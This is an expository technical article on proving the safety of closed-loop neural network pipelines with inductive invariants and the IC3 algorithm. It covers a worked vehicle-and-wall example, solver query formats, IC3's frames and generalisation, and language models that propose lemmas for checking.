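# Formal verification of multi-stage neural network pipelines via inductive invariants

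## Pipelines of neural networks as transition systems

Formal verification means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long done this for circuits and programs. Neural networks are harder to verify because their behaviour comes from many trained numbers rather than written rules. Verification is harder still when several networks work in a chain and the chain's output changes the surroundings that supply its next input. One way to prove such a system safe is to find an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no step of the system leaves. Any such set proves safety for all time, but finding one is hard. IC3, an algorithm from hardware verification, builds invariants automatically from its failed attempts. To see what running IC3 on a chain of networks would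 take, we first have to describe the chain as a transition system, the form on which such algorithms work.

### Networks, stages and loops

A feed-forward network takes a vector of numbers, z(0), and passes it through a fixed series of layers. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, write the output of layer i as

z(i) = σ(W z(i−1) + b)

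where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of biases, both belonging to that layer and constant once training ends. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately. Their networks use ReLU, defined by ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear: once one knows which of its neurons output zero, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid lack this property, and proofs about them need other techniques.

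A pipeline is a chain of components, called stages, in which each stage takes the previous one's output and at least one is a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes several pipelines among the benchmarks of the yearly competition for neural network verification tools. In one, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the task is to prove that the two distances roughly agree. In another, a network predicts the settings of a power grid, and ordinary formulas with squares, sines and cosines then measure how badly the prediction violates the physical constraints. In a third, the language model Sentence-BERT turns a sentence into a vector, and a small classifier sorts the vectors into two classes. The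 proof covers only the classifier, on boxes in a 30-dimensional space that are supposed to contain whatever the language model produces for a sentence and its paraphrases. That the boxes do contain these outputs is an assumption about the classifier's input, and contracts between stages are used to make such assumptions explicit.

Verifiers do not support every chain of networks. A learned index, a database index built from neural networks, uses a first network to choose which of several second-stage networks should handle a query. Verifiers did not support this switch, so the benchmark instead used one larger network trained to do the whole job. Proofs about this network therefore concern a different function from the one the original cascade computes.

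All of these pipelines run once per question, and the property relates the input to the output. A controller, by contrast, acts on an environment, meaning whatever the pipeline acts on and observes, and the environment's next state becomes the controller's next input. In the slides for their paper, Zhou and Tripakis label the network stateless and the environment stateful, because the network computes the same function every time and all memory of earlier actions sits in the environment. The competition's aircraft-taxiing benchmark has elements of both cases. It joins an image generator, which stands in for the camera, to a steering network, and its inputs are the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error plus two numbers for varying surroundings. This pipeline would run repeatedly on a taxiway, but the benchmark covers only one pass.

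*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, states that tools for checking a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. A bound on the output of one pass does not by itself bound the system's state after a hundred passes, because the inputs to the hundredth depend on the previous ninety-nine outputs.

### A vehicle and a wall

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A vehicle moves along a line towards a wall at position 10. Its state consists of a position p and a speed v, neither of them negative. It starts at rest somewhere between 0 and 4. In each step it moves to the position q = p + v, and a pipeline of two stages picks its next speed:

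- Stage 1 estimates the distance left to a stopping point at 9, as d = ReLU(9 − q).
- Stage 2 sets the new speed to d/2.

Both stages are very small neural network layers. Stage 1 is a single ReLU neuron that takes p and v as inputs, each with weight −1, and has bias 9. Stage 2 has a single weight of 1/2, no bias and no activation function. The vehicle is safe as long as p ≤ 10.

From the start p = 4, v = 0, the first steps come out as follows.

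| Step | p | v | q = p + v | d = ReLU(9 − q) | new speed d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.25 | 7.75 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.625 | 8.375 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |

The vehicle stays still during step 0 and acquires a speed. Each later step halves its distance to 9, so it approaches 9 but never reaches it. The same happens from any other starting position between 0 and 4, because the first speed is always half the remaining distance. The vehicle is clearly safe. The more interesting question is what a proof must look like when there is no such simple pattern, as with a trained network of a thousand neurons.

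### States, transitions and reachability

A state assigns a value to every state variable. In the notation of Zhou and Tripakis, a transition system consists of the state variables, a condition Init that picks out the possible initial states, and a transition relation Next, which is a formula over current and next values. A prime marks the next value, so p' is the position one step later. The vehicle becomes:

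- Init: 0 ≤ p ≤ 4 and v = 0
- Next: p' = p + v and v' = ReLU(9 − (p + v)) / 2
- Safe: p ≤ 10

For a system with a network in the loop, the formula Next has two parts. The network part has the form a = f(s), where s is the state and a is the action. The environment part relates s, a and the next state s'. In the example, the network part is a = ReLU(9 − (p + v)) / 2, and the environment part is p' = p + v and v' = a. The action is a temporary name for f(s), not a state variable, and substituting f(s) for a removes it.

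Next is a relation rather than a function because an environment may allow several outcomes. In one of Zhou and Tripakis's test systems, an object moves in a plane, and an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each move. A single state and action therefore have a range of possible successors. The relation includes all of them, and a proof must cover each one.

A trace is a sequence of states that begins in an initial state, with each later state following from the one before by Next. A state is reachable if it occurs on some trace. An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state, and a safety property is a condition that is required to be an invariant.

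The most direct way to check a safety property is to compute the reachable states and see whether any are unsafe. People rarely compute them exactly, because even in the toy example the reachable set has infinitely many pieces. After the start, the vehicle's position lies between 0 and 4, then between 4.5 and 6.5, then between 6.75 and 7.75, and the intervals keep getting shorter as they approach 9, with gaps between them. Many tools instead cover only a fixed number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of a neural feedback system, which has a horizon T and a set of unsafe states for each step from 0 to T. A proof of this kind does not cover any step after T.

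### Three conditions that give safety for all time

An inductive invariant removes the horizon. It is a condition Inv on states that meets three requirements, for which Gurfinkel (2019), in *Unbounded Model Checking*, a set of course slides, gives the customary names:

1. Initiation: every initial state satisfies Inv. In symbols, Init ⇒ Inv.
2. Consecution: if a state satisfies Inv, so does every successor of it. In symbols, (Inv and Next) ⇒ Inv', where Inv' is Inv with primed variables.
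3. Safety: every state that satisfies Inv is safe. In symbols, Inv ⇒ Safe.

These conditions imply safety by mathematical induction. Take any trace x0, x1, x2 and so on. By initiation, x0 satisfies Inv. If xk satisfies Inv, then by consecution xk+1 does too. Hence every state on the trace satisfies Inv, and by the third condition every state is safe. Because consecution covers a single step from any state that satisfies Inv, a one-step check is enough for traces of any length.

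Consecution also takes the most computation to check, because it contains the entire transition relation, including the network's weights. Initiation and safety usually compare simple regions without involving the network. Zhou and Tripakis describe consecution as the most challenging of the three conditions to check.

The converse also holds, because the set of reachable states of a safe system meets all three conditions. Gurfinkel therefore states that a system is safe if and only if a safe inductive invariant exists. This is of little practical help, since the reachable set may have no manageable description (the vehicle's already has infinitely many pieces). Zhou and Tripakis describe the automatic discovery of inductive invariants as hard and generally undecidable.

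### Why a true property can fail the check

The natural first candidate for Inv is the safety property itself, which for the vehicle is p ≤ 10. Initiation holds because p starts at 4 or less, and the third condition holds because the candidate and the property are the same. Consecution fails because the state p = 10, v = 1 satisfies p ≤ 10, but its successor has p' = 11.

Such a state, called a counterexample to induction (CTI), satisfies the current candidate but has a successor that does not. *Predicting Lemmas in Generalization of IC3* (2024) formulates the search for a CTI as a satisfiability problem: find a transition that starts inside the candidate and ends outside it.

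The vehicle can never be in the state this CTI describes, because its position stays below 9 on every trace, as shown above. So p ≤ 10 is true in every reachable state but is not inductive. This is possible because consecution is tested from every state that the candidate admits, whether or not a trace leads there. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), an exchange format for software verification tasks, similarly allows a counterexample to an invariant to jump to any state that satisfies the invariant, even one that no execution visits, and show the failure from there. *Learning the Boundary of Inductive Invariants* (2020) also notes that the CTIs an algorithm encounters need not be reachable.

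The condition p ≤ 10 does not relate position to speed. It allows a state in which the vehicle is at the wall and still moving, which the pipeline would never produce. We can fix this by strengthening the candidate, that is, replacing it with a condition that fewer states satisfy, such as p + v ≤ 10.

Initiation: at the start p ≤ 4 and v = 0, so p + v ≤ 4.

To prove consecution, we assume p + v ≤ 10, that is, q ≤ 10. There are two cases, depending on whether the ReLU is active or inactive.

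- If q ≤ 9, then d = 9 − q, the new speed is (9 − q)/2, and the new sum is p' + v' = q + (9 − q)/2 = (9 + q)/2. This is at most 9.
- If 9 < q ≤ 10, then 9 − q is negative, so d = 0 and the new speed is 0. The new sum is q, which is at most 10.

The vehicle starts at rest and a ReLU output is never negative, so v is never negative. Safety follows because p ≤ p + v ≤ 10.

All three conditions hold, so the vehicle never hits the wall. We proved this without using the table or the halving pattern, and without determining which states are reachable.

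The condition p + v ≤ 9 is also an inductive invariant. It passes the same checks because the first case already yields at most 9. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a smaller example, a counter that starts at 0, increases by one each step and must avoid −3. Both x ≥ 0 and x > −2 are inductive for this counter. For the vehicle, p + v ≤ 10 is the loosest condition that can work, because any state with p + v > 10 goes past the wall on its next move. The reachable set is the tightest. A search may return any invariant between these two, and the simplest one to write down is usually the best choice.

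A candidate can also be too strong. The candidate p + v ≤ 8 satisfies initiation and safety, but the state p = 6.5, v = 1.25, with sum 7.75, has the successor p = 7.75, v = 0.625, with sum 8.375. This CTI appears in the table above, so it is reachable, and any invariant must contain both it and its successor. The candidate is therefore false of the system, although the system is safe, and no further strengthening can help. Finding a CTI does not by itself establish whether the state is reachable. *k-Step Relative Inductive Generalization* (2010) describes how IC3 tries to exclude states that lead in one step to a violation. Much of IC3's machinery serves to keep it from excluding reachable states.

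### What solvers accept as a question

Two families of programs can automate checks like the ones above. One is the SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which decides whether a logical formula over numbers and other data can be satisfied. To test consecution, one gives the solver the negation, and it searches for values that satisfy p ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, p ≤ 10, p' = p + v and p' > 10. The solver can return p = 10, v = 1, or some other CTI. If the candidate is p + v ≤ 10 and the formula for v' is included, it reports that no solution exists, which proves consecution. The format allows almost any environment, including random factors, because the environment is written as part of the formula. But the network must be written into the formula too. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that queries in SMT-LIB, the standard language of these solvers, are self-contained,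 so every weight and every ReLU has to appear in the query. For large networks, such queries become too big for SMT solvers to handle.

A network verifier proves or refutes statements of the form "inputs in this set give outputs in that set". It takes a file that holds the network and a short specification that refers to the network's inputs and outputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that in the competition, the specification describes a counterexample, and the property counts as proved when no input fits the description. For the vehicle, one could ask whether any p and v between 0 and 10 make the pipeline choose a speed above 4.5. None do, since ReLU(9 − q) is at most 9. This property of the pipeline is not the induction check, which concerns p' + v' and so needs the environment as well.

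Network verifiers can handle more of the environment than they could a few years ago. In 2023 Zhou and Tripakis found two obstacles. Existing verifiers could not handle constraints that mix a network's input with its output, such as x' = x + 0.1a, and building the environment into the network failed because the tools did not usually support operations like adding the input to the output. Both obstacles have since shrunk. Roy and colleagues' grammar for version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the verifiers' common query language, allows arithmetic over input and output variables together, so the vehicle's check can be written directly as p + v ≤ 10 and p + v + a > 10. Tools in the 2026 competition handled most benchmarks in the new format, though they fell back on the old one for constructs they did not support. Another of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, combines system dynamics, constraints and control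 policy in one network and directly tests whether a set of states is forward invariant, which is the control engineer's term for a set that no step leaves.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) applies the same idea to boxes. It uses α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to check whether the closed-loop map sends a box of states into itself, and a positive result proves the box forward invariant. No box in p and v works for the vehicle, because if P and V are the largest position and speed in the box, the corner (P, V) moves to position P + V. V would then have to be 0, but the vehicle picks up speed in its first step. The paper's theorem also covers boxes in transformed coordinates, though a person or an algorithm has to find a suitable transformation. In terms of p and q = p + v, a step sends (p, q) to (q, q + ReLU(9 − q)/2), and the box with both coordinates between 0 and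 10 maps into itself.

Non-determinism remains awkward for network verifiers, because a network has only one output per input. A bounded uncertain number can sometimes be treated as an additional input. The taxiing benchmark does this with its two variables for the surroundings, each between −0.8 and 0.8. But if the environment multiplies such a number by the network's output, as the moving object's environment does, the verifier must handle a product of two unknowns, which a tool made only for ReLU layers cannot do.

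## How IC3 builds an invariant from counterexamples

Strengthening p ≤ 10 to p + v ≤ 10 required insight into how the vehicle's position and speed relate. IC3 searches for such strengthenings automatically. Aaron Bradley published the algorithm in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011) and compared its strategy to that of a person writing a proof by hand, who proves small lemmas one at a time and uses earlier ones to prove later ones. IC3 had already come third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, narrowly behind two mature systems that each combined several methods. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton then simplified the algorithm and made it faster in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*, which also gave it its other name, PDR.

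Bradley designed IC3 for digital circuits. The state of a circuit is a fixed number of true-or-false variables, so the number of states is finite, and a SAT solver (an SMT solver's counterpart for purely true-or-false formulas) can perform the algorithm's checks. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a cube is a set of literals that must all hold. A cube that includes every variable describes one state, and a cube with fewer literals describes every state in which those literals hold. The negation of a cube is a clause, which requires at least one of the cube's literals to be false. IC3's lemmas are clauses, so each lemma excludes exactly the states described by one cube.

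### Frames

The obvious way to use a CTI is to find an inductive lemma that excludes it, then repeat the failed check with the lemma as an extra assumption. Bradley describes such an algorithm in *Understanding IC3*. But a useful lemma may not be inductive without other lemmas that the search has not found yet. For the vehicle, p < 10 is true in every reachable state but is not inductive, because the state p = 9.5, v = 1 satisfies it and moves to p = 10.5.

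IC3 can keep such a lemma anyway, because it records for how many steps each lemma is known to hold. It does this with a sequence of frames, F0, F1 and so on up to Fk. Each frame after F0 is a set of conditions, and the states that satisfy them include every state reachable in i steps or fewer, and usually many unreachable ones. The frames always have four properties:

1. F0 = Init
2. Fi ⇒ Fi+1
3. (Fi and Next) ⇒ Fi+1'
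4. Fi ⇒ Safe

The second property means that the frames can only grow, and the third means that each frame covers one more step of the system than the one before. Together, the four properties imply that no violation occurs in the first k steps.

IC3 stops when two neighbouring frames, Fi and Fi+1, are equal, because Fi is then an inductive invariant. The third property becomes (Fi and Next) ⇒ Fi', which is consecution. Initiation follows from the first two properties, and the fourth property is safety.

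### Blocking a state

Suppose the frames up to Fk exist. IC3 asks the solver for a state in Fk that has an unsafe successor. If the solver finds such a state s, either the system is unsafe or Fk contains states that it should not. IC3 records a proof obligation (s, k), which is the task of showing that s is unreachable within k steps, and sends the solver this query:

F(k−1) and ¬s and Next and s'

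A solution would be a state in F(k−1), outside s, from which one step leads into s. If there is none, ¬s is inductive relative to F(k−1). This is weaker than being inductive, since it only concerns transitions that start in F(k−1). But every trace begins outside s, and its states before step k all lie in F(k−1), so none of its first k steps can enter s. IC3 can therefore add ¬s to Fk. It also adds ¬s to the earlier frames, which is sound because, as Gurfinkel shows, a lemma that is inductive relative to one frame is inductive relative to every earlier frame.

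If the query has a solution, the solver has found a predecessor t of s. IC3 must then show that t is unreachable within k − 1 steps. This is a new proof obligation one frame earlier, and IC3 handles it in the same way. After blocking t, IC3 returns to s, which may have other predecessors. If the chain of predecessors reaches F0, it is a real path from an initial state to a violation, and IC3 reports that the system is unsafe.

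In pseudocode, the whole algorithm is short:

```
if an initial state is unsafe or has an unsafe successor: return UNSAFE
F[0] = Init;  F[1] = Safe;  k = 1

repeat:
    while some state s in F[k] has an unsafe successor:
        if not block(s, k): return UNSAFE
    k = k + 1;  F[k] = Safe
    for i = 1 to k-1:                              # propagation
        for each lemma c in F[i] that is not in F[i+1]:
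            if (F[i] and Next) implies c': add c to F[i+1]
        if F[i] = F[i+1]: return SAFE with invariant F[i]

block(s, i):
    if i = 0: return false                         # real path found
    while (F[i-1] and not s and Next and s') has a solution:
        t = the predecessor of s in that solution
        if not block(t, i-1): return false
    add generalise(s, i) to F[1], ..., F[i]
    return true

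generalise(s, i):
    for each literal l in s:
        r = s without l
        if r contains no initial state
           and (F[i-1] and not r and Next and r') has no solution:
            s = r
    return not s
```

The propagation loop moves lemmas forward. IC3 adds a lemma to the frames when it can prove that the lemma holds for some number of steps, and lemmas found later may make it provable for one more step. Once every lemma of Fi has moved into Fi+1, the two frames are equal and the proof is complete.

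In their version of IC3, Een and colleagues leave the safety property out of the newest frame and search that frame for an unsafe state, which makes the separate check on the first line unnecessary. They also replace the recursion with a queue. After blocking a state in one frame, they schedule it for the next, since a state that can reach a violation must be unreachable at every depth for the property to hold. This lets the algorithm find violations deeper than the number of frames it has built, including some that bounded model checking misses.

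Bounded model checking (BMC) is the standard method of searching for violations, and comparing the two shows why IC3 needs only one copy of the transition relation. To look for a violation at step N, BMC writes out the whole trace:

Init(x0) and Next(x0, x1) and … and Next(xN−1, xN) and ¬Safe(xN)

Unrolling the system for N steps gives a formula with N copies of Next and, if Next contains a neural network, N copies of every weight. A negative answer rules out only traces of that length. IC3 instead uses a frame to represent all the earlier steps, so checking whether s is reachable at step k requires only a query about a single transition out of F(k−1). Because the frame is an over-approximation, a positive answer may be a false alarm, so IC3 checks the predecessor in the same way. This replaces one large query with many small ones, and when a frame is too loose, IC3 tightens it and keeps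 the rest of its work.

### From one state to many

Without the function generalise, the algorithm would still be correct, but it would exclude unreachable states one at a time. The lecture slides *Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness* call this state enumeration and note that it does not work in practice because there are too many states. Generalisation removes literals from the cube as long as the solver can still prove the cube unreachable. Each removal makes the cube cover more states, which strengthens the lemma.

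The term ¬s in the query matters mainly at this point. According to the slides, it changes nothing for the original state s, because s was never in F(k−1). Otherwise, IC3 would have found it in an earlier round. But a cube with fewer literals is larger and may overlap F(k−1). The term then excludes steps that start inside the cube, so the query has fewer possible solutions.

Removing a literal enlarges the cube that the step must enter, but it also shrinks the region from which the step may start. A removal that fails on its own can therefore succeed together with a second one, which complicates the search for the best lemma. Een and colleagues note that finding a smallest possible cube takes exponential time, so practical versions try the literals in some order and accept the result. When a SAT solver finds no solution, it can also report which literals its proof used, and IC3 can drop the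 others without testing each one, as long as the cube still contains no initial state.

### The vehicle again

The vehicle's state consists of real numbers, which cause additional problems, but it can still illustrate the steps with bounds such as p ≥ 10 as literals. At the start, F0 is the set of initial states and F1 is p ≤ 10.

IC3 queries the solver for a state in F1 with an unsafe successor. Suppose the solver returns the earlier CTI, p = 10, v = 1. The cube for this state consists of the bounds p ≥ 10, p ≤ 10, v ≥ 1 and v ≤ 1. The query relative to F0 has no solution, since a vehicle that starts at rest is still at position 4 or less after one step. IC3 can therefore block the state in F1.

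Next, IC3 generalises the cube by dropping both bounds on v and the bound p ≤ 10. It has to keep p ≥ 10, because a cube with no bounds would contain the initial states. The resulting lemma is p < 10. IC3 adds it to F1 and queries again, and the solver can now return p = 9.5, v = 1, which leads to 10.5. The same procedure gives p < 9.5. Then p = 9, v = 1.5 gives p < 9, and so on. Each lemma holds for the first step but removes only another slice of the state space.

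The order in which IC3 drops the bounds affects the result. Suppose it drops the two bounds on p first. The remaining cube is v = 1, and IC3 can't drop either of its bounds, so the lemma is that the speed is never exactly 1. This holds after one step, when the speed is between 2.5 and 4.5, and after two steps, when it is between 1.25 and 2.25. But a vehicle that starts at position 1 has speeds 4, 2 and 1 in its first three steps, so the lemma is correct in F1 and F2, but IC3 can never add it to F3.

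Keeping more bounds can also help. The cube p ≥ 10, v ≥ 1 has no predecessor, because stage 2 sets the speed to zero whenever the new position is 9 or more. The lemma "p < 10 or v < 1" is therefore inductive on its own, and IC3 will push it into every later frame. It excludes fewer states than p < 10, which IC3 cannot push into every later frame. IC3 cannot determine in advance which lemma will be more useful.

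If we add the comparison p + v > 10 to the available literals, the cube for the state p = 10, v = 1 has five literals, because the state satisfies the new comparison. If IC3 tries dropping the four simple bounds first, it can remove them all, leaving only p + v > 10. This cube contains no initial state, and no initial state leads into it, because p + v is at most 6.5 after the first step. IC3 therefore adds the lemma p + v ≤ 10 to F1. Since p' = p + v, no state in F1 now has an unsafe successor. IC3 creates F2 and moves the lemma forward, which is valid by the earlier two-case argument for p + v ≤ 10. F1 and F2 are then equal, so the proof is finished with one lemma.

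A proof from simple bounds also exists. The following five conditions together form an inductive invariant:

- p ≤ 10
- v ≤ 7
- p < 3 or v ≤ 3
- p < 7 or v ≤ 1
- p < 9 or v ≤ 0

They describe a staircase below the line p + v = 10. On each stair, the longest possible move ends at or before 10, and the new speed, (9 − p')/2 or zero, is low enough for the stair where the vehicle lands. But if IC3 can only drop bounds, it can use the thresholds 3, 7 and 9 only if they occur in the states the solver happens to return, so the choice of literals matters as much as the search.

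### Where the time goes

Een and colleagues measured a handful of runs and found that blocking took about 80% of the time, most of it in generalisation, and propagation took the other 20%. Generalisation is slow because every attempt to remove a literal requires a solver query. It also determines how many states IC3 must block later, so shortening it tends to add more time elsewhere than it saves.

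In experiments by Een and colleagues, IC3 solved far more problems when its cubes covered more states. When the solver returns a predecessor, it assigns a value to every variable, including those with no influence on the step. Een and colleagues set each variable in turn to "unknown" and recompute the step. If the target cube is still certain to hold, they drop the variable, so the proof obligation covers many states from the start. Their version solved 38 of 274 hard industrial circuit problems with a ten-minute limit. Without this technique it solved 11, and Bradley's original program solved 21. Removing the term ¬s from the query did much less harm, reducing the number of 2010 competition problems solved from 723 to 704.

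Propagation also keeps the queries small, because when a stronger lemma arrives in a frame, IC3 deletes the weaker ones that it makes redundant. Performance fell drastically with propagation switched off, but it recovered almost completely when Een and colleagues removed unneeded lemmas by another method.

IC3 always terminates on a finite system. Each new lemma excludes at least one more state from a frame, and as long as no two frames are equal, each frame contains at least one state that the previous frame lacks. The number of frames can therefore exceed the number of states by at most a small constant. This bound is enormous for a real circuit, and Een and colleagues stress that it does not explain why the algorithm is fast in practice. The speed must come from the lemmas, and much of the later work on IC3 tries to improve them.

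### Working harder on each lemma

When IC3 fails to drop a literal, the solver returns a state that leads into the enlarged cube, called a counterexample to generalisation (CTG). The standard method then tries a larger cube that contains both the original cube and the CTG, and it gives up on dropping the literal if that cube includes an initial state. CTG generalisation, which Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi proposed in 2013, first tries to block the CTG. Suppose IC3 is trying to prove p < 10 in F2, while F1 still contains the state p = 9, v = 1, which moves to position 10. IC3 can block this state because no initial state reaches it in one step. If IC3 can remove all such states from F1, it can add the stronger lemma to F2.

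The extra attempts take time and are wasted on easy states. *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (Su, Ci and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes. The first, EXCTG, also tries to block any predecessors of the CTG, up to a limit. The second, DynAMic, chooses the generalisation method according to difficulty, which it measures by counting how often IC3 has failed to block each state. While a state's count is below 10, IC3 generalises that state's predecessors by the standard method. It uses CTG generalisation from 10 and EXCTG from 40.

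Su and colleagues tested all four methods on 536 circuits from the 2019 and 2020 hardware competitions, with a one-hour limit per circuit. The standard method solved 398, CTG generalisation 407, EXCTG 415 and DynAMic 432. EXCTG took longer than the simpler methods on most circuits and gained only on the hard ones, whereas DynAMic was about as fast as the standard method. The gain therefore came largely from deciding when the extra effort was worthwhile. But all of these methods build lemmas from the literals they are given. A more thorough search could try more combinations of bounds on p and v, but it would never produce p + v ≤ 10 unless that comparison was already available.

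### Lemmas proposed by language models

Some circuits are impractical to verify using only clauses over single bits. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders and must get the same result. The proof needs the invariant r1 + r2 = r3 + r4, where the four terms are stored intermediate values. A person can write this invariant in one line, but expressing it as clauses over individual bits requires a number of lemmas that grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

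Their system, CIll, asks a language model, ChatGPT-5.2, for the missing condition. The model reads the circuit's source code and a CTI, then proposes assertions to exclude the CTI. BMC searches for a reachable state that violates them, and a further query checks whether they rule out the CTI. IC3 then tries to prove each assertion while assuming the others, which is sound provided all the proofs succeed. If IC3 runs out of time, CIll switches to k-induction, which assumes a property for several consecutive steps instead of one. CIll returns any failure to the model as a new counterexample. A wrong proposal can waste time but cannot produce a false proof, because every assertion must pass the model checker.

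The tests checked whether three processor designs, NERV, PicoRV32 and SERV, comply with the RISC-V instruction set. Three existing proof engines together solved 146 of the 222 checks within five hours. CIll proved all 43 remaining checks for NERV and PicoRV32, although one proof exceeded its time limit, but none of the 33 for SERV. SERV processes numbers roughly one bit per clock cycle, so the shortest trace that exposes a wrong assertion can be close to 100 steps long, and BMC often fails to find it. The checks for multiplication and division used simpler substitute operations. CIll failed with real 32-bit multiplication because its version of IC3 works on individual bits and the resulting SAT problems were too hard.

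*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces IC3's generalisation step with a language model. The system, IC3Syn, works on distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers agree on a result or share a resource. The states of these protocols contain sets and functions, so there is no natural list of literals to drop. An ordinary IC3 loop finds a bad state and traces its predecessors back. When it reaches a state with no predecessor in the earlier frame, the model proposes 10 to 15 clauses that would exclude that state. One checker discards any clause that is false in a reachable state, and another tests whether the rest are inductive relative to the frame. If the model keeps failing, IC3Syn excludes only the bad states it has collected.

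With the IC3 loop, Claude Opus 4.6 found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test. It solved 23 when Cao and colleagues instead asked it for complete invariants and returned the errors to it. On a two-phase commit protocol, which makes several computers either all carry out a change or all abandon it, the model failed in all 44 attempts without the loop. Many of its clauses were correct, but each attempt also contained some that were too strong, and the failed check did not show which ones. With the loop, the model solved the same protocol in two calls, and the run took 171 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, solved 27 of the 29 protocols with the loop. This comparison is good evidence that IC3's division of the problem into single bad states contributes a great deal, beyond the strength of the model.

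The IC3 loop only checks protocols with a small, fixed number of participants. Cao and colleagues therefore used the proof system TLAPS to prove separately that each invariant is inductive for any number of participants. Language model agents wrote most of the proofs, and TLAPS checked them.

None of the circuits or protocols in these three studies contained a neural network. CIll spent most of its time waiting for the language model. By contrast, IC3Syn ran for 4,525 seconds on its hardest protocol, a version of the consensus mechanism in the database MongoDB, and spent much of that time in the solver, where a single inductiveness check could take more than 400 seconds.

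## Running IC3 on a system that contains a neural network

IC3 queries a SAT solver about single steps, and any program that answers those queries correctly can replace the solver, whatever the transition relation contains. In principle, a network verifier could answer them for the vehicle or for a controller with thousands of neurons.

No published tool appears to run the full IC3 loop in this way, although most of the parts exist. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) tabulates tools for checking trained controllers and does not list IC3 among the methods. The closest attempts each have only half of the combination of IC3 and a network verifier. Researchers have tried nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, on neural policies, but it is not a network verifier. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential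 Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a network verifier but does not search for an invariant as IC3 does, so somebody must supply one. A second formula, the controller monitor, states which actions are acceptable in which states. The verifier looks for a state inside the invariant where the network chooses an unacceptable action, and if there is none, the controlled system is safe for any number of steps.

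### What each query becomes

Let g be the closed-loop map, which runs the network on the current state and then applies the environment to get the next state. For the vehicle, g takes (p, v) to (q, ReLU(9 − q)/2), where q = p + v. If the environment is uncertain, g takes the unknown quantities as extra inputs. Each IC3 query is then a claim about g on a set of states.

| Step of IC3 | Claim to prove or refute | If the verifier cannot decide |
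|---|---|---|
| Find a CTI | No state in Fk has an unsafe successor | Fk may still need lemmas, but IC3 has no state to block |
| Test relative induction, or find a predecessor | No state in F(k−1) outside s has a successor in s | IC3 can neither add ¬s nor name a predecessor |
| Generalise | The same claim for a larger cube r | Keep the literal |
| Propagate a lemma c | Every successor of a state in Fi satisfies c | Leave c where it is |

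Relative induction and the search for predecessors share a row because a single query does both. IC3 also checks whether a cube contains an initial state and whether two frames are equal, but neither check involves the network.

An SMT solver can take the negation of each claim directly, as long as the network is small enough to write out. A network verifier needs the claims translated first. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this for α,β-CROWN, which tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. F can combine network layers with arithmetic, sines, cosines and other supported operations, so it can include all of g. If the environment contains something the verifier does not support, a bridge predicate can separate the two checks, as in Zhou and Tripakis.

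The verifier requires the set of inputs to be a box, but IC3's frames rarely are. Li and colleagues solve the same problem for other certificates by moving the set's constraints into the property being verified. "If A, then B" becomes "not A, or B", and the verifier must show that at least one alternative holds at every point of a surrounding box. To test whether p + v ≤ 10 is inductive, the verifier would check whether all p and v between 0 and 10 satisfy p + v > 10 or p' + v' ≤ 10.

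This works well if every lemma is a single inequality, because "not A" is then a plain list of alternatives. Lemmas with two parts take more work. The lemma "p < 3 or v ≤ 3" fails only if both parts fail, and α,β-CROWN accepts such combinations only after the user expands them into separate lists of alternatives. The five staircase conditions for the vehicle become 8 lists, and twenty two-part lemmas would become over a million. The term ¬s in the relative induction query increases the number further, so it may be better to omit it. Omitting it did little harm in Een and colleagues' tests on circuits. Another option is to write the whole frame as one expression with minimum and maximum, which α,β-CROWN supports, though the bounds would probably be looser.

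### When the verifier cannot decide

α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. It then tries bound propagation, which pushes bounds on the input through the whole expression to get guaranteed bounds on the result. If these are too loose, it splits the box and tries again on the parts until it has settled every part or run out of time. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

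IC3 remains sound if it treats "unknown" as a failed proof, because it never adds a lemma without a proof. During generalisation and propagation, this only makes the lemmas weaker or slower to spread. Blocking is harder, since IC3 can't continue without either a lemma or a predecessor. One solution is to treat the boxes that the verifier failed to settle as possible predecessors. Any real predecessor of s must lie in one of them, so if IC3 blocks them all one frame earlier, s is blocked too. But the boxes may contain no real predecessor, so if a chain of them reaches the initial states, IC3 has to look for a real path by running the system from states in the first box. If it finds none, it can only split the boxes further or report "unknown".

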